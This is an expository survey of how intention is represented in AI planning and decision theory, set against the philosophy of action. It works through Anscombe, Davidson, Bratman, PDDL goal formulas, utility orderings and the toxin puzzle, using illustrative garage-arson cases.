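# Formal representations of intention in AI and the philosophy of action

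## What an intention is and how a representation of it can be tested

An intention is something a person has settled on doing, or the purpose for which she does it. People rely on the idea to predict what others will do, to decide whom to blame, and to make arrangements that depend on someone else turning up. Philosophers of action, who study the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them, have argued since at least the 1950s over what an intention is. Computer scientists came to the same problem because a program that plans needs a record of what it is to achieve, and a program that works alongside people needs a way to infer what they are trying to do.

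AI researchers have represented an intention as a logical formula that a planning program must make true, as numbers attached to outcomes, as an operator in a formal logic, as a plan held in memory, or as a pattern of dependence in a causal model. Each form captures part of what the everyday word covers, and much of the difficulty in comparing them arises because researchers have different parts in mind. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note that concepts such as manipulation, legal responsibility and blame depend on intention, but that no theory of intention applicable to AI agents is universally accepted.

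### Three senses of the word

The usual starting point is the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's division of the topic under three heads, at the beginning of *Intention* (1957). Suppose that on Monday a woman decides to paint her kitchen on Saturday. She then has an *intention for the future*, because she is settled on doing something later, though she may not yet own a brush. On Saturday morning she drags the kitchen table into the hall. The *intention with which* she drags it is her purpose in doing so, which is to clear the room for painting. Dragging the table is also an *intentional action*, something she does on purpose, whereas scratching the floorboards with it is an accident.

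One of these senses can apply where another does not. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) points out, a person can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, and so have an intention for the future without yet acting on it. Someone who drums her fingers on a desk for no particular reason acts intentionally without any further purpose. Anscombe nonetheless thought it implausible that the word has three unrelated meanings, and most philosophers since have tried to explain how the three are related.

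Writers differ on whether an agent intentionally brings about a result that she foresees but does not intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts some such results as things she does intentionally, while Anscombe used "intentionally" more narrowly. The narrower usage is more convenient for comparing formal systems because it distinguishes "on purpose" from "knowingly". In this usage, a result that the agent foresees but does not act in order to bring about is a *side effect*, and producing it is not an intentional action.

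In philosophy, *intentionality* is the property that mental states have of being about something, which is distinct from intention. A belief that the garage is insured and a hope that it will burn down both have intentionality, because they are about the garage, but neither is an intention to burn it. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, separates the two uses because AI researchers encounter both. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, and "intentional" there has the sense of aboutness. Lee Se-dol took that stance when he played Go against the program AlphaGo and asked himself what a rational opponent would do to win. He found the stance useful, but that doesn't show whether AlphaGo had any intention for the future.

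### What Anscombe, Davidson and Bratman contribute

Anscombe identified intentional actions by a question. O'Brien's *Actions and questions* quotes her as saying that they are the actions "to which a certain sense of the question 'Why ...", namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. The reply "I did not know I was doing that", for example, shows that the question does not apply. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is a hard case for her, because it answers a question "Why?" but mentions a cause and gives no reason for acting. The question still applies when the reply is "For no particular reason", which just reports that there was nothing further to say. Anscombe added that a person cannot do one thing in order that another should happen while accepting that the first will prevent the second. She also denied that calling an action intentional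 mentions some extra feature present at the moment of acting. If she was right, it is a mistake to look inside the agent, or inside the program, for a tag that makes a movement intentional.

The philosopher Donald Davidson asked what makes a reason the one that an agent acted on. He gave his answer in a 1963 essay, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001). A *primary reason* consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. The attitude may be anything from a moral principle to a passing whim. If James goes to church with the intention of pleasing his mother, he has some favourable attitude towards pleasing her and believes that going will do it. But someone can have a reason for an action and perform it without acting for that reason. James might want to please his mother, know that churchgoing pleases her, and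 go for the music. Davidson held that the "because" in "James went because he wanted to please his mother" is the "because" of ordinary causation, so the primary reason for an action is its cause.

This account has a well-known gap. Suppose a man intends to shake as a signal to his confederate, but the intention makes him nervous, and he shakes from nerves. His intention caused the shaking, yet he did not shake intentionally. A causal theorist therefore has to specify how an intention must cause a movement for the movement to be intentional. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think this is hopeless, while others expect an account of bodily guidance to supply the answer. Anscombe rejected the causal reading altogether. Davidson kept it, but he changed his mind about which sense of intention is basic. In 1963 he thought it was acting with an intention, but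 in the 1970s he concluded that the other two senses depend on intending to act.

Michael Bratman, also an American philosopher, began with intentions about the future. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) describes people as planners who settle matters in advance so that their later activities fit with each other and with what other people are doing. Intentions are typically parts of these plans, which are partial. For example, a person may decide to visit her sister in March and leave the choice of train for later. Her intention to visit then prompts her to think about trains. On this view, intentions are distinct from desires, and from any combination of desires and beliefs, partly because they must meet a stricter standard of consistency. Bratman called a set of intentions *strongly consistent*, relative to the agent's beliefs, if she could combine them all into a single plan that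 is consistent with those beliefs. Someone can reasonably want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today, even if she knows she has time for only one, but intending both would violate this standard.

Bratman used this standard to argue that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In his example, an ambidextrous player plays two difficult video games at once, guiding a missile towards a target in each. There is a reward for hitting either target, but she knows that she cannot hit both, because the machines shut down if she is about to hit both at once. Trying for both is still sensible, since it raises her chance of hitting one. Suppose she hits target 1 through skill, in just the way she was trying to. She hit it intentionally. If that required an intention to hit target 1, then by symmetry she also intended to hit target 2, and she held two intentions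 that she knew could not both succeed. Holding both would be irrational, but she was not irrational to try for both targets. Bratman concluded that she intended something, perhaps to try for each target, but did not intend to hit target 1.

The philosopher Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's account has too many intention-like states and splits the phrase "intention with which" into two senses. A critic can instead say that the player does intend to hit both targets, and that good reasons sometimes outweigh the demand for consistency. The dispute matters for building agents because a designer who enforces strict consistency among a program's stored plans cannot also treat the list of those plans as a complete record of what the program does on purpose.

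### The garage cases

One example can be used to compare quite different formalisms. Bob, Carl and Dana each own a garage and burn it down, knowing for certain that the fire will bring an insurance payment and destroy a car belonging to Alice. Bob does it for the payment, and Carl does it to destroy the car. Dana would like both results, but she acts only for the payment, and the loss of the car plays no part in her decision. Bob's case comes from Ward and colleagues, who use it to illustrate a side effect. Carl's and Dana's cases are variants made for comparison, and the numbers below are illustrative.

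| | Cost of the fire | Value of the payment | Value of the car's loss | Total for lighting the fire | Acts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | the payment |
| Carl | −2 | 0 | 10 | 8 | the car's loss |
| Dana | −2 | 10 | 10 | 18 | the payment only |

Leaving the garage alone is worth 0 to each of them, so all three do better by lighting the fire. An onlooker would see the same act and the same results in all three cases. Bob and Carl differ in what they value, so a formalism that includes their values has at least the information needed to tell them apart.

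Dana's case is harder because each of her reasons would have been enough on its own. If either benefit were removed, the fire would still leave her 8 ahead. Suppose a twin with the same values and beliefs lit the same fire purely to destroy the car. Every number in the table would be the same for the twin, and only the last column would differ. Dana and her twin have the same reasons but differ in which ones they act on, which is Davidson's distinction between having a reason and acting on it.

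### Five tests

The tests below check a representation of intention against cases in which ordinary judgement is fairly firm.

1. *Side effects*: does the representation separate what the agent intends from what she merely foresees? Bob intends to collect the payment and only foresees the loss of the car, while for Carl it is the other way round.

2. *Commitment*: does the representation settle when an agent keeps an intention and when she drops it? If Bob decides on Monday to burn the garage on Friday, he should drop the plan when his insurer cancels the policy on Wednesday, but not merely because he wakes up on Thursday feeling lazy. (Commitment here means keeping an intention, and planning around it, until the agent achieves it, finds it impossible or loses her reason for it; Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque made it the centre of their logic of 1990.)

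3. *Reason acted on*: can the representation express that Dana acted for only one of her two reasons? A record that she wanted both results, expected both and lit the fire leaves this open.

4. *Description*: can an act be intended under one description and not under another? In an example of Davidson's, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler; Davidson counts one action with four descriptions, and the man's wish to turn on the light explains the flipping but not the alerting. (Anscombe's man at a pump, who sends poisoned water to a house, raises the same question.)

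5. *Context*: can the same movement count as a different intention in different circumstances? A driver who raises an arm as he approaches a turn is signalling, while the same movement towards a friend on the pavement is a greeting.

The fourth and fifth tests, description and context, are easy to confuse. The description test changes only the words for an event, while the context test keeps the bodily movement fixed and changes the surroundings, which changes what the agent is doing. Davidson, who took the driver example from the philosopher A. I. Melden, cautioned that the approaching turn and the rule about signalling show only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm. They do not show that he raised it for that reason, since he might have been stretching. A system that infers intentions from the surroundings can therefore do well on the context test and still fail to identify the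 reason the agent acted on.

A representation that fails some of these tests may still be adequate for its job. Bridewell lists the functions that people expect intentions to serve and argues that any one system may need only some of them. A planning program that is not connected to execution may not have to commit to anything, although its users will expect it to store the results of its deliberation. If the program also carries out its plans, they will expect it to treat those plans as commitments. AlphaGo beat human champions even though, on his informal reading, it chooses each move in isolation and does not commit to later ones.

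It matters to a court whether Bob formed his plan on Monday or on the spur of the moment, because the law, as Bridewell notes, separates crimes planned in advance from crimes of passion and from negligence. Side effects matter to courts too, but not always in the way they matter to philosophers. In the legal terms that Ward and colleagues adopt, *direct intent* covers only results that the agent desired, whereas *indirect intent* also covers almost certain side effects, so Bob intended to destroy Alice's car only in the indirect sense. A planner that has to find a way to collect the payment can ignore that difference. Bridewell advises researchers who claim that a system has intentions to name the particular functions they mean, tie them to the system's task, and explain why those functions are enough.

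## A goal as a logical condition in a planner

A simple way to give a program an aim is to write down a condition and have the program search for actions that will make it true. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes such a program, designed for a robot at the Stanford Research Institute that moved about and pushed boxes. The program's model of the world was a collection of logical statements. Each action the robot could take had an *operator* with a precondition (what must hold beforehand), an *add list* of statements that become true, and a *delete list* of statements that may stop being true. The goal was also a formula. Nilsson and Fikes wrote the task of pushing a box to place b as ∃u (BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), which is true when some box is at b.

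Green's earlier system needed a separate axiom to establish that a box stays put when the robot walks somewhere else. STRIPS left unchanged anything an operator did not list, so the designer had to write an action's by-products into the same lists as the effects someone might want.

In 1998 Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which became the standard way to write planning problems. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) explains that a domain description contains the operators, and a separate problem description contains the objects, everything true at the start, and the goal. Fox and Long kept to McDermott's maxim "physics, not advice", so the language describes what actions do to the world and leaves the search to the planner.

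### Bob and Carl as planning problems

Classical planning assumes that only the agent's actions change the world, that each action has a predictable result, and that the planner has complete information. A *state* is then a set of atoms, which are simple statements such as "the garage is standing", and any atom outside the set is false. An operator applies in a state that contains all its preconditions, and it produces a new state:

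new state = (old state − deletions) ∪ additions

A *plan* is a sequence of operators, each applicable in the state that the one before it produced, and it solves the problem if the goal formula is true in the last state. Bob's case looks like this:

- Initial state: {standing, insured, car-intact}
- Operator *burn*: preconditions {standing, insured}; additions {paid, car-destroyed}; deletions {standing, car-intact}
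- Goal: paid

The one-step plan *burn* leads to {insured, paid, car-destroyed}, which satisfies the goal. Carl's problem is the same except that its last line is "car-destroyed". He gets the same plan and the same final state, so nobody could tell from the plan alone whose it was. Inferring a goal from behaviour is a separate problem, which inverse planning addresses.

The two goals give different results when the circumstances change. Suppose Alice has driven her car away, so the designer removes its destruction from the effects of *burn*. Bob's planner still returns *burn*, while Carl's has to find another way to destroy the car or report that there is none. STRIPS would reach these results by comparing the present model with the goal, choosing an operator relevant to the difference, and treating that operator's precondition as a new subproblem. If Bob had no policy, "insured" would become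 a subgoal and the plan would begin with buying one. When Alice's car is still there, its loss is in the predicted final state, but it never becomes a subgoal for Bob. A goal condition therefore does well on the side-effects test.

Dana's case is harder to represent. The goal "paid" correctly states what she acts for, but it makes her representation identical to Bob's and omits her wish to see the car destroyed. The goal "paid and car-destroyed" wrongly represents her as acting for both results. A goal condition can therefore express the reason she acts on only by leaving out the reason she has but does not act on, and the designer must know which is which.

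### Causal links as a record of means

Some planners keep a fuller record of why each step is in the plan. They build the plan by gradually adding actions and constraints, a process Weld (1994) calls refinement in *An Introduction to Least Commitment Planning*. McAllester and Rosenblatt, in *Systematic Nonlinear Planning*, gave a simple algorithm for doing this without fixing the order of steps too early. A dummy "start" step supplies the initial state, and a dummy "finish" step has the goal as its precondition. Whenever one step supplies a condition that another requires, the planner stores a *causal link* between them. If a third step could come between them and undo the condition, it threatens the link, and the planner has to move that step or find another solution.

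If Bob and Carl must first buy petrol, their plans contain these links:

- Bob: buy-petrol —(has petrol)→ burn —(paid)→ finish
- Carl: buy-petrol —(has petrol)→ burn —(car-destroyed)→ finish

Bob's and Carl's plans have the same steps but differ in the last link. Having petrol is an instrumental goal for both men. Only Carl's plan has a link that carries the destruction of the car, so a later step that repaired the car would threaten his plan but not Bob's. This is the closest a classical planner comes to representing intended means.

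However, a causal link records what the plan uses an effect for, which may differ from the goal of the person who performs the step. The difference matters in story planning, where one program plans for several characters. Suppose an author needs Alice to lose her car so that she will take a train. The link then connects Bob's fire to Alice's journey through the destruction of the car, but Bob still lights the fire for the money. *Narrative Planning: Balancing Plot and Character* (2014) describes Riedl and Young's planner IPOCL, which supplements causal links with *frames of commitment*. A frame records which effect a character is committed to achieving, and the planner must also find an earlier event that motivates the character to pursue it.

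*Narrative Planning: Compilations to Classical Planning* (2014) points out that the last step of a frame must achieve the intended goal, and that the character who has the intention must perform that step. Characters therefore cannot delegate a goal they intend, or try several means and fail. A later extension, which *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) describes, marks some planned actions as not executed so that characters can fail. This matters for any account of intention because people often intend things they never bring about.

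### Costs, preferences and constraints

A goal formula is either true or false in the final state. Suppose Bob could also get his money by selling the garage, without damaging Alice's car. Both plans make "paid" true, and a classical planner may return either. Adding "car-intact" to the goal would rule out the fire, even if the fire were the only way to get the money.

Fox and Long's version of PDDL lets the user attach a *metric*, a numerical expression for judging plans. They note that the same initial state and goal can have entirely different best plans under different metrics. A planner may also search without the metric and use it only to score the result. A metric can include penalties for by-products. If the fire scores 2 and the sale scores 4, with lower scores being better, the fire is the better plan, but a penalty of 3 for the loss of the car raises its score to 5 and makes the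 sale better.

Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added goals that a plan is allowed to miss. The user labels a condition as a preference and gives it a weight, and each violation adds that weight to the plan's penalty. The number of violations depends on how the user writes the preference. A single preference that all tourists visit Paris counts as one violation however many of them miss the city, but with a separate preference for each tourist, there is one violation for every tourist who misses it.

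In PDDL3, a plan is valid if the whole sequence of states satisfies the goal, whereas in earlier versions only the last state had to satisfy it. A user can require a condition to hold always, at some time, at most once or within a deadline. A goal can therefore distinguish a Bob who insists that Alice's car stay intact throughout from one who would be content to destroy it and replace it before the end. *On Compiling Away PDDL3 Soft Trajectory Constraints without Using Automata* (Percassi and Gerevini, 2019) shows how to translate soft constraints of this kind out of a planning problem, so that a planner doesn't need special machinery for them.

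These repairs can represent trade-offs, but they handle Dana's case less well. If the payment and the loss of the car are both preferences with a weight of 10, her file is the same as that of her twin, who acts only to destroy the car. Once the weights cover everything she cares about, they amount to a utility ordering over outcomes, and the file doesn't mark which result she acts for.

A metric also does not determine what happens after the planner returns the plan. If Bob's insurer cancels the policy on Wednesday, the stored sequence of operators contains no instruction to drop Friday's fire. *An ASP Methodology for Understanding Narratives about Stereotypical Activities* (Inclezan, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) uses a theory that ties each plan to its goal, so its system can infer that a restaurant customer whose soup is free does not go on to pay for it.

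### Geib's example of opening the hand

An operator can also contain hidden assumptions about its intended use. Christopher Geib's entry in Stone and Levison's *CLiFF Notes* (1995) considers an agent that opens its hand while holding an object. If another object supports the one in its hand, the agent has stacked them. If nothing supports it, the object falls and may break. Geib complained that existing planners needed separate operators for stacking and dropping, which enlarged the search and hid that the movement was the same.

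Pednault (1991), in *Generalizing Nonlinear Planning to Handle Complex Goals and Actions with Context-Dependent Effects*, had already presented a method for planning with effects that depend on the situation, and PDDL has conditional effects too. They correct a mistake in the *burn* operator above:

```
(:action burn
  :precondition (standing garage)
  :effect (and (not (standing garage))
               (not (intact car))
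               (destroyed car)
               (when (insured garage) (paid))))
```

The earlier version made insurance a precondition of lighting the fire, so Carl's planner would have bought a policy before burning an uninsured garage, even though Carl has no interest in the payment. In the new version, insurance affects only whether the payment arrives. With effects written this way, goal conditions do fairly well on the context test, because the situation determines which effects occur and the goal specifies which of them the agent is aiming at.

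Geib (1992), in *Intentions in Means-End Planning*, more radically proposed abolishing preconditions. He argued that the conditions an action needs depend on its purpose. Unstacking a block takes five movements: going to the block, grasping it, lifting it, carrying it to the table and releasing it. If the agent only wants to clear the block underneath, lifting is enough, even if the last two movements fail. Similarly, someone asked to pick up block A when block B is on top can move B first, lift both together, or pull A out from under B. Which is acceptable depends on whether she minds B breaking.

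Geib's planner, ItPlanS, stores *positive intentions*, which are commitments to act, and *negative intentions*, which are commitments not to act in certain ways. Anything else is unintended. The agent can use an action for any of its effects, and the action succeeds if it achieves the positive intention. Bob would not light the fire if he had a negative intention against destroying cars, but he has no intention about the car either way. This is closer to ordinary judgement than a single goal formula is, although "unintended" covers both results the agent foresees and accepts and results it never considered.

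Geib accepted that more actions fail without preconditions. A driver looks for causes such as a potato in the exhaust pipe only if the car won't start. ItPlanS likewise looks for causes after a failure, so it must store knowledge of what commonly goes wrong. Geib reported using it successfully in three domains: a two-handed blocks world, a project called SodaJack and short-order cooking. All three are much tidier than the situations in which people usually ask about intentions.

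### Translating requests into goals

A goal formula can use only the terms that the domain's designer has supplied. If the domain has no atom for defrauding an insurer, nobody can set fraud as a goal for Bob's planner or forbid it. This representation passes the description test for Davidson's man at the switch only if the designer has listed turning on the light and alerting the prowler as separate effects.

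Researchers now use language models to translate ordinary requests into PDDL goals. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on 90 requests, most of them for testing video games. Employees of their company wrote the requests, and more than half came from people who had never used PDDL and had not seen the domain files. PDDL could express 45 of the 90 requests in the given domain. Each model received the domain, a list of objects and the request, and had to reply with a goal clause or explain why none was possible.

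The models were right in 92 to 96 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with two false positives (a goal clause for an inexpressible request) and one false negative (a refusal of an expressible one). GPT-4.1 did worst, with four false positives and two false negatives. False positives were common until the researchers added examples of inexpressible requests to the prompt. The researchers counted any refusal of an inexpressible request as correct without checking the explanation, so the scores may overstate how well the models identified what was missing. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

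Other results look much worse. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that over 96 per cent of PDDL translations on a benchmark called Planetarium had correct syntax, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent had the correct meaning. Planetarium dates from 2024, so those figures probably describe older models. It also tests the translation of whole planning problems, which is harder than writing the goal alone. In *TESS* (2026), a system for planning household tasks, perfect translation would have raised the success rate by 2.0 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for perfect simulation of the actions. One failure came from misreading a request to clean two pans "before anything else" and move them to the stove "when finished", which created a conflict that stopped the search from reaching any valid end state.

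Balyo and colleagues list requests that a goal condition cannot express. Some set a deadline, such as harvesting 10,000 resources within 20 minutes. Others specify repetition (jumping ten times), compare two ways of doing something, or check that an action is impossible. "Build an army of 5 tanks" is deliberately ambiguous, because "tank" could mean several units. The classification is lenient in places. For example, it includes "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" among the expressible requests, although a goal clause can state the amount but not the urgency.

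PDDL3 could express the deadline, but not "Eliminate a bot with a shotgun", at least not directly. Its constraints describe only states, not actions, so the designer would need to add a predicate recording which weapon eliminated which bot. The STRIPS formula for pushing a box has the same gap, since it would also be true if someone else had carried the box to b. Such mistakes are harder to notice than the one with the pans, which left the system without a plan. If a model translates the shotgun request as "bot eliminated", the planner can return a valid plan in which the player uses a pistol.

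## Intention as a utility ordering

In decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit her beliefs and values, the agent ranks her options and takes the best one. Her intention is the option she ranks highest. On this view, a planner that has weights for everything the agent cares about needs nothing else to represent her intention.

### From preferences to numbers

A *preference ordering* ranks options from worst to best, allowing ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives two conditions for it. *Completeness* requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one or finds them equally good. *Transitivity* requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A. Someone who breaks transitivity can lose money by trading in circles, swapping A for B and B for C and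 then paying to get A back.

With a finite set of options, any numbers that increase with the ranking can represent it. If an agent prefers lighting the fire to leaving the garage alone, 8 and 0 represent that preference no better than 1 and 0 do. To measure how much she prefers one thing to another, decision theorists use lotteries. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. She is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must score 3/4.

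John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 when this method works for all of an agent's preferences. They added two axioms to completeness and transitivity:

- *Continuity*: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: if B is at least as good as A, it remains so when the agent mixes each of them with the same chance of a third option C.

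An agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if some *utility function* u, which assigns a number to each outcome, represents her as maximising expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU(L) = Σ p(outcome) × u(outcome)

The utility function u is unique up to positive linear transformation, which means that au + b represents the same preferences whenever a is positive. For example, 4u + 1 changes the holiday scores from 0, 3/4 and 1 to 1, 4 and 5 without changing the preferences they represent. The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but comparisons between intervals still hold. Because the scale is arbitrary for each person, utilities can't be compared between people, so Dana's total of 18 and Bob's total of 8 do not show that she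 wants the fire more than he does.

Critics of the axioms cite cases of a kind that the economist Maurice Allais introduced in the 1950s. Many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33 per cent chance of $2,500 to a 34 per cent chance of $2,400. The first choice only adds a 66 per cent chance of $2,400 to both options in the second, so the pattern violates the independence axiom and no utility function over these money prizes represents it.

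### The garage cases as orderings

Bob, Carl and Dana order the two acts alike, since the fire scores 8, 8 and 18 against 0 for leaving the garage alone. To tell them apart, a designer has to ask how they rank combinations of results that the fire never produces in the story. These are the totals after a fire, including its cost of 2:

| Result of the fire | Bob | Carl | Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment, car destroyed | 8 | 8 | 18 |
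| Payment, car intact | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| No payment, car destroyed | −2 | 8 | 8 |
| No payment, car intact | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Bob prefers a payment with the car intact to a destroyed car with no payment, and Carl has the opposite preference. Only the first row can happen, but decision theory has always required preferences over impossible options. Leonard Savage's 1954 version requires them for every assignment of outcomes to states of the world, including an "act" that produces a miserable wet stroll even when it isn't raining. An economist who equates preferences with choices would have to observe Bob in other situations to fill in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices, so Bob can have the relevant preference without facing the choice.

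No such extension helps with Dana. If the payment has probability p and the car's destruction has probability q, the fire's expected utility for her is −2 + 10p + 10q. The same formula holds for her twin, who lights the fire purely to destroy the car. They rank every lottery alike, and those rankings fix the utility function except for its zero and unit, so measuring their preferences more finely would not distinguish them. A designer could write the motive into the outcomes, for example by separating "payment, sought for its own sake" from "payment, merely welcome", but he would have to know which reason Dana acted on before he could assign the numbers.

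Utilities alone also identify side effects less well than the contrast between Bob and Carl suggests. Bob assigns the fire a utility of −2, but he lights it on purpose because it is his means to the payment. He assigns the loss of the car a utility of 0 and does not intend it. If he regretted the loss and scored it −3, lighting the fire would still have a net utility of 5, and the loss would still be a side effect. The value of a result therefore doesn't determine whether an agent intends it. A designer also needs to know which results cause which others, so some later accounts combine utilities with a causal graph.

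The context test is easier, because Savage's acts can have different outcomes in different states. Raising an arm can inform other drivers near a turn or greet a friend. The result of the description test depends largely on whose outcomes the table contains. If it contains only those that Davidson's man at the light switch recognises, it leaves out alerting the prowler. The table may include that outcome if the modeller supplies the list, even though the man has never thought of it.

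### Ties, deliberation and later selves

Bratman's case for treating intention as a separate state begins with ties between options. Philosophers call these Buridan cases, after a donkey that starves between two equally good bales of hay because it has no reason to choose one over the other. Suppose the woman who is visiting her sister in March finds the nine o'clock and ten o'clock trains equally good, and settles on the nine o'clock. She then sets an alarm, tells her sister when to meet her, and stops reading the timetable. Her preferences do not explain this change in her behavior, because she still ranks the trains equally.

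Some options cannot be ranked against each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Kay finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. A seventh day would improve the holiday but still not make it better than the course, so the original two options were not tied. The philosopher John Broome showed how a series of reasonable choices between such options can leave someone worse off. Abraham cannot weigh obeying God against saving his son Isaac, so he may reasonably set out for the mountain to sacrifice Isaac. At the foot of the mountain he still cannot weigh them, so he may reasonably turn back. He has then damaged his son's trust for nothing and would have done better to stay at home. A settled intention, either to make the sacrifice or to save Isaac, would have kept him from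 switching.

Agents also have limited time, and a settled plan narrows the options they have to consider. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani imagines someone who has decided to cook pasta on Saturday. She can ignore music shops and anything that conflicts with the plan. No person or program with limited resources can rank every available option at every moment, though an agent that did so would not need this help.

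The last part of the case concerns an agent's dealings with her later self. Ulysses wants to hear the sirens and then sail home, but he knows that once he hears them he will want to stay. Decision theorists distinguish three ways of choosing here:

- A *naive* chooser assumes that he will follow whatever plan looks best now. He sails past unbound and ends up on the island.
- A *sophisticated* chooser predicts his later choices and works backwards from them. He has the crew tie him to the mast and reaches home humiliated.
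- A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it when his preferences change. If he can manage this, he sails past unbound and still gets home.

Only resolute choice gives the earlier plan any authority over the later decision. A sophisticated chooser re-optimises at each step and predicts his own future choices as he would any external event.

### The toxin puzzle

In Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, a billionaire offers you a million dollars if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day and do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect the intention, and the money will be in your account by the morning, hours before the time for drinking. You are free to change your mind once you have it. Let the million be worth 100 and the illness −1:

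| | Drink | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | 99 | 100 |
| Did not intend to drink | −1 | 0 |

By the afternoon the scanner has settled which row you are in, and refusing is better by 1 in both rows. If you re-optimise, you will refuse. You know this at midnight, so you cannot intend to drink, and you get 0. A person who could be relied on to carry out the plan would get 99.

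The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention, hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink, or arranging to forfeit your assets to a political party you detest if you back out.

Kavka argued that if intentions were inner commands, you could watch the clock and issue one at midnight. He concluded that they are dispositions to act based on reasons for acting. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin but no reason to drink it, and only a reason to drink it can support the intention. This is a difficulty for the view that an intention is just the top-ranked option, because the value of having an intention can differ from the value of carrying it out. Kavka's account also implies that a stored record is not enough to establish an intention. A program could write "drink the toxin" into its list of plans at midnight and delete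 the entry a minute later, but the entry would not be an intention, since the program was never disposed to drink.

David Gauthier and Edward McClennen hold that drinking the toxin is rational. In their view, a rational agent deliberates in whatever way best serves her concerns, even when this requires an act that does not serve them. People who re-optimise do worse in cases like Kavka's than people who stick to a plan that was worth adopting. Many philosophers find this view hard to accept, because it implies that someone who already has the money should make herself ill for no further benefit.

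Bratman's version of resoluteness is more limited. He thinks a planner should consider how she will see things at the end of her plan, and should normally avoid changing it in ways she will regret. Warren Quinn's self-torturer illustrates this. He wears a device with settings from 0 to 1000, and each week he can take $10,000 to raise the electric current by an amount too small to feel, but he can never permanently go back. Every step looks worthwhile, but together they lead to agony. If he plans to stop at a low setting and then continues, he will regret it, whereas someone who wins the million in Kavka's toxin puzzle and then doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret. The argument for resoluteness is therefore stronger in cases of temptation than in Kavka's.

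Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that even temptation requires it. Someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web has to stop in time to finish the memo, but she need not have planned in advance when to stop.

### What reconsideration costs

Decision theorists can reply that much of this stability is available without a separate state of intention. People who worry about their later preferences can change their future incentives. An employee who keeps putting off saving for retirement can join a scheme that deducts contributions from her pay and penalises withdrawals, which gives her an ordinary reason to keep saving later. Kavka had to rule out such arrangements for his puzzle to work.

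A re-optimiser can pass the commitment test more easily than one might expect. If Bob's insurer cancels his policy on Wednesday, the value of the fire falls from 8 to −2, and he drops the plan. If he wakes up lazy on Thursday and the effort now subtracts 4 from the fire's value instead of 2, the fire is still worth 6, and he goes ahead. He behaves like a committed agent without storing an intention. But his constancy depends on one option being clearly better than the others. If two options were nearly equal, small changes in mood or information could make him switch back and forth.

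He would be steadier if reconsidering a plan lowered his utility. Doyle (1994), in *Rational Distributed Reason Maintenance for Planning and Replanning of Large-Scale Activities*, proposed revising part of a plan only if the expected utility of finding and revising it is higher than that of using the original. Suppose the time and trouble of going back to the timetable would lower the woman's utility by 1. With a 10 per cent chance of finding a train that is better by 5, she can expect to gain 0.5, so she should not look. If she hears of a strike and the chance rises to 60 per cent, the expected gain is 3 and she should look. The loss from reconsidering also explains why she stays with the nine o'clock train when another is equally good, but not how she picked it in the first place. Working out the expected gain also takes time.

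Cariani builds his account around this difficulty. He imagines that you have booked a trip to New York to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. You could compare how desirable the two trips are overall and reconsider if the concert trip were sufficiently better, but that comparison is nearly all of the deliberation you were trying to avoid. He also criticises a method by Schut and colleagues that compares the estimated value of the current plan with that of further deliberation. In their model these estimates are rough measurements of the agent's surroundings, and he sees little gain in describing them as reasoning about reasoning.

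His own proposal uses the *determinants* of desirability, the separate factors that make an option attractive. Some of these are known at little or no cost. The agent reconsiders when an alternative beats the current intention on at least one of them by more than a set threshold:

dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current) > τᵢ

Each factor dᵢ has its own threshold τᵢ, and the two options must be answers to the same question, such as how to spend the weekend. If you rate the artist 9 and the musical 5, and the threshold for performers is 3, the concert becomes an option again. You may still choose New York after thinking it over.

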